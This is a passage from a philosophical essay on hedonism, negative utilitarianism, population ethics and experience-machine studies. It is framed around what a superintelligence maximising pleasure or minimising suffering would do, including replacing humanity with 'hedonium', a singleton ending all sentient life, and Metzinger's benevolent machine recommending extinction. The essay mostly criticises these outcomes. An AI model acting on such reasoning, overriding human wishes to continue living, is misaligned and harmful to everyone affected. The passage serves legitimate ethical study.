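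The machine would create a vast number of minds that each feel a faint contentment, rather than a smaller number in ecstasy, if that produced more pleasure from the same resources.

The hedonist philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks we should accept the conclusion. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he argues that we can get from the first world to the second by steps that each look like an improvement. For example, suppose there are ten people at 100 units each. We raise them to 101 and add ten more people at 50, who are glad to be alive. Then we level everyone at 80, so the better-off lose 21 each but the worse-off gain 30. Next, we raise all twenty to 81, add twenty more at 40, and level everyone at 62. If we continue long enough, we reach an enormous population with very little each.

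A critic has to say which step made things worse, or claim that a series of improvements can end in a worse world. The critic might object that adding less happy people creates inequality, but Tännsjö replies that those people have no complaint, since they wouldn't otherwise exist.

He also tries to weaken the intuition against the conclusion. He argues that we may be judging which world we would like to live in rather than which is better, and that we can't really imagine trillions of lives. We may also be picturing misery, although a life barely worth living could be much like an ordinary one, with bad years nearly cancelling the good. Finally, he asks whether it would be better for ten billion happy people to use up the Earth's resources and be the last generation, or for people to continue for millions of years in modest circumstances.

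In his most striking example, ten billion blue whales live contentedly for eighty years, never hungry or worried, and have 1,000 units each. The larger population consists of people like us, who have 1 unit each after their anxieties and bereavements are counted. Many readers won't find the whales' world obviously better, but this may be because the human world contains love and music, which a hedonist can't count separately from the pleasure they give. The example shows that a very happy population isn't always clearly preferable to a larger, less happy one. It does little to support preferring a galaxy of faintly contented processors to ten billion flourishing people, because in that comparison the smaller population has the love and music.

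### Better successors

One can argue for replacing humanity without relying on tiny pleasures. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that we will be able to build conscious minds with any morally relevant traits we like, and without ageing, cruelty or unfulfillable desires. These successors could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics.

Shiller starts from the principle, which most people accept, that it would be wrong to damage the climate for a small gain to ourselves, even if the people who suffer would never have been born had we acted differently. This suggests we can have duties about how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good way to accept this while denying that we should greatly improve future lives when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. He concludes that if the same land and energy could support artificial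 beings with much better lives, the decent thing for us to do as a species is to let them replace us.

Some would object that difficulty gives human life its depth. Shiller answers that designers could include whatever difficulties do their creations good, and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on the ideal amount. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they'll value solvency more later. Others would rather improve human beings, but Shiller replies that our bodies weren't made to be easy to modify, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He would allow a few small human communities to remain for the sake of those who value diversity.

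Shiller's principle applies only if we would sacrifice comparatively little, which is the most doubtful part of his argument. He thinks the last generations could live comfortably, with their artificial descendants for company. But many people want human grandchildren and hope that humans will continue what they have built, and giving that up might be a large sacrifice. He also accepts that a reader who finds the conclusion unacceptable may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

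Shiller's successors have friends and projects, and he thinks something of value would be lost if we filled the Earth with identical creatures, however good their lives. The LessWrong essayist who defends hedonium as the right aim for AI goes further, arguing that we would want it ourselves if we understood it. In the essay's analogy, a man called Jack has only ever seen one-dollar bills, so a bigger pile of money has always been worth more. When he is offered a small pile of hundreds, he takes the big pile of ones instead. We may be making the same mistake about variety and human company, confusing them with happiness because they have always accompanied it.

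The essayist asks us to compare an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class life with an equally long one spent staring at a blank wall, in which every moment has the highest possible "valence", or roughly how much you would choose to live that moment again. The second life is supposed to look better once we stop imagining that the wall is boring.

People do add boredom to such examples without noticing. But the argument depends heavily on how it defines valence. I might choose to relive the day my son was born before any other day, and still not want a life made up of copies of it. The argument also assumes that whatever we care about must show up in somebody's experience. A parent who wants a living child, and not merely the belief in one, will deny this. The essayist suggests that readers who remain unconvinced have further confusions to clear up. They may, but then no answer a reader could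 give would count against the theory.

### The utility monster

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice we make than we lose. Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to it. Nozick thought this unacceptable, and many philosophers have since treated the monster as a reason to reject the theory.

Such beings may become possible to build. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls them "super-beneficiaries" and describes several ways digital minds might get more wellbeing from each resource than people can. They could need less energy. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. They could think thousands of times faster, and so fit many years of experience into one. Their designers could also remove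 the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment.

Shulman and Bostrom say that simple utilitarianism implies that, once such minds exist, we should give them everything and let humanity perish, unless we are still useful to them. The hedonist can make this sound less monstrous by pointing out that the resources might go to a large population rather than a single mind. It is hard to picture one life a million times as good as ours, but easy to picture a million good lives, and we generally approve of sending food where it will keep the most people alive.

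*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for failing to distinguish one being whose interests outweigh ours from many beings whose interests do so collectively. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks fairness between individuals counts, but not to the machine, which considers only the total. A consistent hedonist therefore has to defend the single monster as well, and can say that our reaction depends on which side we are on. If hens could follow the argument, they might call us the monster, and our treatment of them is harder to justify because we don't get enormous pleasure from a cheap chicken sandwich.

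Giving up utilitarianism wouldn't remove all of the difficulty. Suppose a government recognises digital minds as citizens and pays every citizen an equal basic income. If digital minds can copy themselves in minutes, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. The government would have to favour humans or restrict copying, and Shulman and Bostrom think either policy needs a justification that doesn't resemble old excuses for oppression. A government can look for such a justification, but having one would make no difference to what a machine that maximises V does.

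### Judging it best and wanting it built

Many utilitarians who would call this future the best possible don't want anyone to build the machine. Part of the reason is a distinction between what makes an act right and the best method for deciding what to do, which the *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe* attributes to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. An act may be right because it has the best consequences, but people may get better consequences by following fairly simple rules, such as not seizing power, even for the general good.

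Someone who accepts this case still has many reasons to be cautious. The builders might define pleasure wrongly and fill the galaxy with programs that feel nothing. Governments might go to war to stop them. There is also little hurry. If the machine could produce pleasure at a steady rate for a billion years, waiting a thousand years would lose one millionth of the total, so a delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by slightly more than one in a million.

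Shiller says his argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on anyone. He would instead have humanity dwindle through people having fewer children. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as the ideal, and humans could still be far richer than they are now. This compromise, like Bostrom's Milky Way preserve, appeals to people who want to hedge against moral error or avoid a fight, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

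This restraint offers other people only limited reassurance. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also defend Sidgwick's view that an act that would be wrong in public may be right if nobody finds out, so a utilitarian who publicly opposes the machine may act differently in private. And Tännsjö holds that if we can produce only one of two worlds, we ought to produce the better one, other things being equal. Other things might not be equal if, for example, we had to kill innocent people or break promises. But these matter to a hedonistic utilitarian only through their effects on pleasure and suffering, so if she became confident enough that the machine would work, then by her own theory she ought to switch it on.

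## The view that ending suffering comes first

A machine that maximises V will cause a billion units of torment if doing so produces a billion and one units of bliss, even when different beings feel the torment and the bliss. Negative utilitarians think this trade is wrong, although they agree with hedonists that only how lives feel matters.

Their view goes back mainly to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper thought that suffering calls directly for help, and that there is no similar call to make a man happier when he is already doing well. He also denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another's pain. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this passage in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), then argues against the theory that grew out of it.

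### Why suffering might weigh more

A nurse with ten free minutes could ease one patient's pain or find a better film for another who is already comfortable. Almost everyone would ease the pain. A classical utilitarian would too, because relieving the pain is the larger gain. If evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, as Shulman argued, V already accounts for that by giving those pains a high intensity. To disagree with the classical utilitarian, a negative utilitarian has to claim that suffering counts for more than equally intense pleasure.

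The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* tests this with a choice between dying painlessly now and having a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect experience machine. You would never see your family again, so you couldn't be enduring the torture for their sake. Anyone who would rather die seems to think that even forty years of bliss can't make up for that week. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45 per cent refused even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The survey was small, and people who imagine torture may be reporting fear more than a considered comparison.

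*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence, from nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People thought a population needed more happy than unhappy members to be good on balance. The paper also describes an earlier pilot study in which 14 people could press a button to give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. However, pressing the button means inflicting pain, which many of us would refuse to do however much pleasure resulted. When Caviola and colleagues asked how good or bad it would be for the world to contain one more person, participants rated adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. So people give suffering extra weight in some comparisons, but these results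 offer little support for ignoring pleasure.

Some negative utilitarians deny that pleasure is good in itself. Sotala and Gloor find this view in Epicureanism and Buddhism. On this view, when we aren't enjoying ourselves we soon crave pleasure, and the craving is a kind of suffering. Pleasure helps by making us forget boredom, thirst and tight shoes for a while. Someone calmly absorbed in work isn't in bliss, but their state needs no improvement because nothing is bothering them.

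Knutsson (2019) goes further in *The world destruction argument* and writes that he has never noticed an experience of his own that deserved to be called positive. After major achievements he mainly felt relief. If this is true of everyone, V has no positive experiences to add up. Many people would reply that a good joke feels good even when nothing was wrong beforehand. Knutsson suspects that he and they disagree about how to label experiences, and he isn't sure what more can be said.

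### Strict, weighted and threshold forms

The strict form of negative utilitarianism drops pleasure from V, and weighted forms multiply suffering by some number, such as two or ten. In threshold forms, pleasure can make up for ordinary pains like toothache, but no amount of it can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity.

We can compare a world that has 60 units of pleasure and 40 of suffering with an empty world and with a paradise that has 100 units of pleasure and no suffering.

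| World | Both count equally | Suffering counts double | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pleasure, 40 suffering | 20 | −20 | −40 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 pleasure, no suffering | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If suffering counts double, the mixed world scores 60 − 2 × 40 = −20, so an empty world would be better. The mixed world's score turns negative once the weight on suffering exceeds 1.5. But paradise still scores 100, so a machine with this goal would end life only if it could create nothing better. A superintelligence that could make hedonium would have a better option, because hedonium that contained no suffering would keep its full score even if suffering counted a thousand times as much as pleasure. This machine would probably take the same four steps as the classical one, but with more care to limit any pain it caused along the way.

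On the strict form, paradise and the empty world tie at zero. But if paradise has even a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a single toothache, its expected suffering is above zero, and the machine will prefer the empty world. Ord also describes a "lexical" form, on which pleasure breaks ties but can never make up for any suffering. A lexical machine would choose paradise over the empty world if paradise were certain to contain no suffering, but with the same small chance of a toothache it would choose the empty world.

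The threshold form has no column because the totals don't show how severe the suffering is. The mixed world might still score 20 if its 40 units of suffering are all headaches and disappointments, but it may be worse than an empty world if they include one person's torture.

### Trouble for every form

Ord objects to the strict form by imagining a joyful world, free of suffering, that is about to lose almost everything good in it, leaving its people with only muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian would see no reason to prevent this. Against the lexical form, he imagines that someone in the joyful world pricks a thumb while smelling a rose. The scent more than makes up for the prick, but the lexical view implies that we should reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to prevent the prick.

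His objection to weighting depends on how a "unit" is defined. If a unit of suffering is equal to a unit of pleasure in moral importance, it can't also count double. If the two are equal in their effect on a person's wellbeing, weighting will forbid some trades that benefit everybody. Suppose each of us would gladly accept 5 units of suffering in training for 10 units of pleasure in running a race. If suffering counts triple, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so the machine should stop us from training although we'd all be better off. A negative utilitarian could try to compare felt intensities directly, but that requires a common scale for pleasure and pain, which the classical formula also needs.

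The philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines another choice between two outcomes. In one, everyone gets a century of bliss and then a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else feels nothing. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a strict negative utilitarian who adds up pains must choose the torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering responds with a case against classical utilitarians. In one world, nobody feels anything for a century. In the other, one person is tortured for the whole century, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny pleasure at the end. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's torture, so a classical utilitarian must choose the second world. I find that at least as hard to accept as Gustafsson's result, and a threshold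 view avoids both.

The threshold itself is harder to defend. Ord imagines a row of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If every pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough pleasure could make up for the agony. A defender can reply that the row has a sharp line somewhere. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that someone could consider extreme suffering worse than any number of mild pains without believing in a sharp line between them.

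People who dislike the threshold view may still find it difficult to escape. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives it from two claims that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy lives we add to the world, we make it worse overall if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.

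Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. Together with claim 1, these assumptions imply that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, then a million tortured lives would be no worse than a billion slightly bad ones, and the same reasoning would apply to any number of tortured lives, contradicting claim 1. By claim 2, for a happy population of any size, some number of slightly bad lives would more than cancel it out. One tortured life is worse than all of those, so it also outweighs the whole happy population.

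Mogensen doesn't insist that we accept this result. A hedonist who adds up welfare will reject claim 1 and say that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion people in agony. This mirrors the repugnant conclusion, which Tännsjö already accepts.

Mogensen also doubts that Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas supports the threshold view. The city's joy depends on one child's misery in a locked room, and a few citizens walk away when they learn of it, though leaving does nothing for the child. We may sympathise with them because it is wrong to use a child like that, rather than because the city's happiness is too small to outweigh her pain. Mogensen's own reaction changes if the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but people would have to give up that happiness to save her.

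### A benevolent machine that recommends extinction

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence whose makers have given it their values. It wants to help people and understands ethics better than they do, which they acknowledge. It knows that they want happiness for all sentient beings, but after studying them it concludes that they are implicitly committed to something more important, minimising suffering.

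The machine starts from the factual claim that biological creatures almost never have lives that are good or even neutral on balance, and that evolution has equipped them to deceive themselves about this. It also finds that suffering brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, so it isn't simply the reverse of joy. That would explain why we think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to cheer up someone who is content. The machine adds that nobody can suffer from not existing, and concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on the planet.

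Metzinger expects that most people could never accept this, and he blames "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to prolong our own existence. He means the scenario as an aid to thinking about the ethics of AI, says it "is not a prediction", and gives it no probability. Anti-natalists believe that people should stop having children, but they generally don't want to kill anyone.

The conclusion follows only if missing out on pleasure is no loss. An empty world has no suffering, but on the total view its lack of pleasure counts against it. A contented old man might overrate his life because of existence bias, but that doesn't mean his afternoons in the garden felt bad. It is also hard to see how he could defend his view, since the machine can attribute any disagreement to the bias.

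In *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, Contestabile (2022) notes that surveys such as the World Happiness Report suggest that more people are happy than suffering. But he calculates that the world's total turns negative if suffering is given the extra weight that participants gave it in experiments by Caviola and colleagues. Whether suffering predominates then depends on a moral weighting that life surveys can't supply. The extra weight may also count some suffering twice, because a woman who rates her life at seven out of ten has presumably allowed for her migraines already.

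Metzinger grants that his factual claim might be false, or that we could make it false. In what he calls "Scenario 2", meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology give human lives a positive balance, perhaps with the machine's help, or free us from pleasure and pain. He adds that wild animals would go on suffering and that probably even a superintelligence couldn't save them. It seems strange that a machine that can redesign human brains couldn't also help animals. If it could, anyone who gives pleasure some weight would have a good reason to prefer Scenario 2 to non-existence.

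Gloor, in *A reply to Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, is sympathetic to the idea of existence bias and to putting suffering first. But he objects that the outcome depends on what the machine's makers meant by "ethics", which Metzinger leaves open. If they build it to infer people's values from their choices, it will never conclude that people are wrong to want to live. They could instead build it to work out what people would want if better informed and more consistent, but there are many ways to do that, and different ways may give different answers. Either way, the makers will have made some of the important moral decisions before the machine begins.

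Gloor thinks we might accept an unwelcome answer if the machine could persuade us by honest argument that the answer followed from our own values. If it couldn't, we would have to decide whether to trust the way we had built the machine or our own judgment that the outcome was unacceptable.

### The ruler with the weapon

A machine that had the strict goal from the start wouldn't need to persuade anyone. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive will certainly suffer some before they die if the ruler doesn't use it, so strict negative utilitarianism makes it the ruler's duty to use the weapon and become a "benevolent world-exploder". Smart thought this would plainly be wicked.

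Popper had proposed two other principles alongside reducing suffering, which were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. Smart replied that we resist even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, whereas the explosion would leave nobody to suffer later. According to Ord, Popper accepted that the conclusion would follow if the principle were a general test of right action, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. A machine with a single supergoal would have no other rules to limit how it pursued that goal.

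Human negative utilitarians have practical reasons not to try to end sentient life. Knutsson points out that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and that sentient life might evolve again if something did. If only humans died, there would be more room for suffering wild animals and nobody left to help them. An attempt to use AI could go wrong and spread suffering far beyond Earth. But a singleton could overcome most of these difficulties. It could end sentient life on Earth, remain to prevent its return, and look for suffering elsewhere.

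Mogensen sees extinction as the most serious problem for the threshold view too, but he gives two reasons why the objection is weaker there. One could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad, and a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. Neither reason helps much if a machine is built to bring about whatever ranks highest. The machine would have to be very sure that no such life would ever occur anywhere before it ruled out extinction.

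Knutsson replies to Smart that ordinary utilitarians face an equally serious objection, so they can't use the ruler as a reason to prefer their own theory. He doesn't claim that the ruler should use the weapon. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described what he called the Replacement Argument, that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy new people take their place. Philosophers still cite Smart's argument but have largely neglected Jamieson's.

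Knutsson finds killing for the sake of pleasure harder to defend than killing to prevent worse harm. We accept some killing to prevent worse harm, as when a vet puts down a badly injured horse or a police officer shoots a gunman, but not to make room for happier people. Suppose the machine could kill everyone in the mixed world from the table and create a new population with 300 units of pleasure and 200 of suffering. A classical machine would do it because V would rise from 20 to 100, but a strict negative utilitarian machine would refuse because suffering would rise from 40 to 200.

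Classical utilitarians might reply that their theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson says that they would need to explain how to count situations. The reply has some force while nobody can replace people with happier beings, but a superintelligence may almost always be able to. Knutsson's comparison is no objection to those who think that killing people against their will is wrong regardless of the totals of happiness and suffering, because they can reject both theories.

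### Redesigning life instead

In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) calls himself a negative utilitarian but proposes to redesign the biology of humans and other animals so that nothing suffers. He calls this the abolitionist project.

Pearce doubts that wealth or social reform can end suffering alone, because people tend to return to a partly inherited level of wellbeing. He considers electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, but thinks the uniform bliss they would produce would leave people unresponsive to their surroundings and uninterested in raising children. Better drugs might help, though he would rather people were born happy than took medicine all their lives. He therefore favours genetic changes that raise everyone's normal level of wellbeing far above neutral while leaving room for ups and downs. A person who touched a hot stove might feel a sudden drop from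 great happiness to mild contentment, and pull her hand away. His model is the few people who are exceptionally cheerful by temperament and still respond sensibly to events.

This sounds much more attractive than Smart's explosion, and Pearce stresses that people don't have to be utilitarians to support it. He thinks abolishing suffering is urgent in a way that making people ever happier is not. But none of the scores in the table would reliably lead a machine to choose his world. A classical or weighted machine would go on to make hedonium if it could. For a strict machine, his world would at best tie with extinction, and the machine would choose extinction if the redesign took years during which people still suffered, or carried any risk of failure. To get Pearce's future, the makers would have to specify it in the goal.

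Gloor gives a reason why they might. He thinks that people who want to reduce suffering should look for a future that has broad support, contains comparatively little suffering and has safeguards against going badly wrong. Universal anti-natalism would almost certainly lack broad support. Scenario 2 could gain it if people with many different views liked the details. Gloor would even allow some suffering to remain. If other people's utopia includes rock climbing, with its aching muscles and moments of fear, he thinks it would be very uncooperative to object.

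### When is extinction bad?

Philosophers who study human extinction distinguish the process of dying out from the state that follows. Some think extinction is bad only if the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. Others think the absence of people is itself a great loss, whether of future happiness or of music, science and unfinished projects. A third group thinks it would be better if humanity no longer existed, although most of its members oppose killing people to bring this about.

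People who hold these views would judge Metzinger's machine differently if it persuaded everyone by honest argument to stop having children. Those who care only about the process may not object if the last generation doesn't suffer too much. Those who count the loss of the future will call it a catastrophe; Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Those who think it would be better if humanity didn't exist can welcome the result.

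Smart's weapon would painlessly kill people who want to go on living. Almost everyone in all three groups would condemn its use, though someone who thinks that death can't harm the person who dies might see nothing bad in the process if it were instant. People who worry about losing the future would disagree about replacement by happier minds. A hedonist among them will say that nothing of value is lost because the new minds have more pleasure, while someone who wanted human music and human grandchildren will say that almost everything of value is lost. Pearce's redesign kills nobody and lets humanity continue, but a person who values our present nature could still think that something had been lost.

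## The case that pleasure is not the only good

Someone who wants human grandchildren and human music, and wouldn't accept blissful strangers in their place, is probably a value pluralist. She can agree with the hedonist that pleasure is good, that agony is terrible, and that a life without enjoyment would be poor whatever else it contained. But she denies that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake.

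Her claim is easier to defend than the hedonist's, which a single exception would refute. Shelly Kagan offered one in 1994, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts. A businessman is happy because his family love him and his colleagues respect him. In another version, they are deceiving him for their own gain, but he never finds out, and his life feels the same. Most of us think the deceived man has the worse life. A machine that maximises V would rank the two lives equally, and would arrange the deception if that took slightly less effort.

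### Nozick's argument, step by step

Nozick's experience machine is a harder test, because anyone who refuses it gives up pleasure to stay in the real world. In his 1974 version, users come out every two years. In his 1989 revision, they plug in for life and forget having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to look after other people.

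Nozick thought that we want to do things, not merely feel as if we were doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain sort of person, and a body floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), he suggested that we may want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the simplest argument that people have built on this:

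1. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect to the machine.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people would not connect.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows, but a hedonist can reject the first premise. Her theory is about what is good for people, and people often choose things that are bad for them. A better version, slightly condensed, looks for the best explanation of the refusals:

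1. Judged from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality really is good for people in itself.

If so, hedonism is false. Experiments are relevant to both the second and third premises. The second is a factual claim that philosophers mostly took for granted until about 2010, and the third depends on there being no better explanation.

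### What people choose

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in a 2010 experiment reported in The Chronicle of Higher Education. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and then whether they wanted to unplug. He told one group nothing about their life outside, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

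Weijers then tried to write a scenario in which neither option was more familiar than the other. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. He must now choose to live permanently in the machine or in reality. The students had to say which would be better for him, ignoring any effects on other people.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, recruited people online and gave them Boris's choice, but changed it so that he would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested a tidied-up version of Nozick's offer on American adults. Some also read that all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own.

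| Experimenter | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, life outside unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, or return to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, or return to riches in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | About 80 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
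| Weijers | Enter the tidied-up machine | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends gone | 101 | 68% |

Philosophers answer much as Weijers's students did. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents in 2020 would not enter the machine and 13 per cent would. In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, say that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter. A philosopher might stay out for her children's sake and still believe that she would be better off inside. But the survey also asked directly about wellbeing, and 53 per cent of 967 respondents accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 19 per cent a desire theory, and 13 per cent hedonism or something close to it.

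### Fear of change

De Brigard attributed the refusals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He defends this explanation again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), where he adds risk aversion. His best evidence is the Monaco group, half of whom stayed in the machine although a splendid real life was waiting for them. That choice is hard to explain by a love of pleasure or reality. But the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves the machine has to start again without the people they know, so the students may have stayed for their friends.

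The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the result for the prison group, of whom 13 per cent wanted to leave. That makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a maximum security jail. When De Brigard's students knew nothing about the alternative, only 46 per cent stayed in the machine, whereas 84 per cent of Weijers's students stayed out of it. If people cared only about avoiding change, those figures should be roughly equal. The two studies used different students, and De Brigard's group had only 24, but the gap is large.

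Rowland adds that De Brigard reversed the status quo bias instead of removing it, because his students are asked to imagine that they are already in the machine. The scenario with Boris avoids this problem. In an earlier run of that experiment, 48 per cent of 93 students chose the machine for Boris when he had never been in it, and 60 per cent of 124 chose it when he had already spent half his life there. A difference of that size could just about be due to chance. Weijers later broke down the 40-point gap between Nozick's scenario and the final one with Boris. He attributed 12 points to neutralising status quo bias, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing irrelevant details. Status quo bias therefore seems to be real but fairly modest.

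### Distrust and wording

Many people don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might fail. Weijers thought another tenth had been misled by their own imaginations. In 2018, Guido Löhr found the same kinds of mistake, such as a philosopher refusing because his girlfriend would be sad. These mistakes were behind 46 per cent of philosophers' refusals and 39 per cent of other people's.

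Of Weijers's students, 66 refused the machine and 13 accepted. If we strike out 44 per cent of the refusals and keep every acceptance, 37 refusals remain, so the students still reject the machine by nearly three to one. This probably discards too many refusals, because Weijers counted "unnatural" as a mistaken reason, although the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own complaints. On the other hand, people don't always know why they chose as they did, and a student who refused out of nervousness about machines may give a more respectable reason.

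In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still has her real job and her real husband, though she may feel delighted at a funeral. So the pill mainly tests whether people think feelings ought to fit the facts. Its popularity needn't mean that only the tank and the electrodes had put people off, because it is also what we'd expect if people care about staying in touch with the world. Even more people, 89 per cent, accepted another pill that improved overall functioning.

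### What is left

In Weijers's later work, the largest shift in responses came from removing people's family and friends from the real world. The share who thought they should accept the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Much of what we call wanting reality may be wanting to be with particular people. Pluralists can accept this, since they count friendship as a good, and the machine already offered perfect imitations of those friends. But hedonists can explain the shift too, because a real world without your family and friends is lonelier, which increases the machine's advantage in pleasure.

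People who had felt depressed that week were also more likely to accept. Weijers warned that he had looked at many variables without correcting for that, so this could be a fluke. But the result makes sense, because someone with little pleasure in her life has more to gain.

Rowland thinks many people believe that contact with reality is good for us but pleasure counts for more, a view that fits most of these results. People who hold it would leave the machine for Monaco more readily than for prison, and would choose the machine for Boris if it made him much happier. They should also choose reality when the two lives are equally happy, as 73 of Rowland's 81 participants did. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists who take the earlier experiments to show that there is no widespread intuition against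 their theory, but Rowland's result makes that claim hard to defend.

Critics object that Rowland gave participants no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that everyone had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is what Weijers and others call the freebie problem. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose reality for Boris, because he loses nothing by it and there is a small chance that it is worth something. But most of Rowland's participants explained that reality mattered in itself, and nothing suggests that they were convinced hedonists allowing for a small chance that they were wrong.

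Much of the evidence against hedonism survives, though it is weaker than it used to look in textbooks. Most people seem to give reality some weight when they lose no pleasure by choosing it, and a large minority, perhaps a majority, still choose it even when they would lose a lot. The experiments can't support Nozick's stronger assumption that almost everyone would refuse to plug into the experience machine.

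In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis tested the scenario closest to what the superintelligence would plan. She described a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and asked whether this was a good future that we should try to achieve. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. Disgust at the thought of heroin may have affected the answers, and so may the mistaken idea that the people in the machines would be bored. Her question also mixes what is good for individuals with what is right for everyone, so it is a poor test of hedonism about wellbeing, but the answers are reasonable evidence that people don't want this future.

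### One perfect moment on a loop

A person in Nozick's machine still remembers yesterday and makes plans for tomorrow, even if she is wrong about both. The superintelligence might not create anyone like that. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once technology is good enough, maximising pleasure will probably no longer mean maximising happy lives.

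At present only creatures with lives can feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more of it has to make some creature's life go better. People who hope for a huge future population therefore tend to imagine simulated people who fall in love, learn things and paint pictures. Bostrom once treated creating as many worthwhile lives as possible and maximising total wellbeing as roughly the same aim. But a hedonistic maximiser would value lives only for the pleasure in them.

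The essayist imagines a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend. The machine simulates his state of mind, then the sight and sound of her saying yes, and runs those few seconds again and again. This takes much less computation than simulating the years in which they met, quarrelled and made up. He will never marry her, and if the machine simulates only what he can see and hear, his girlfriend doesn't exist.

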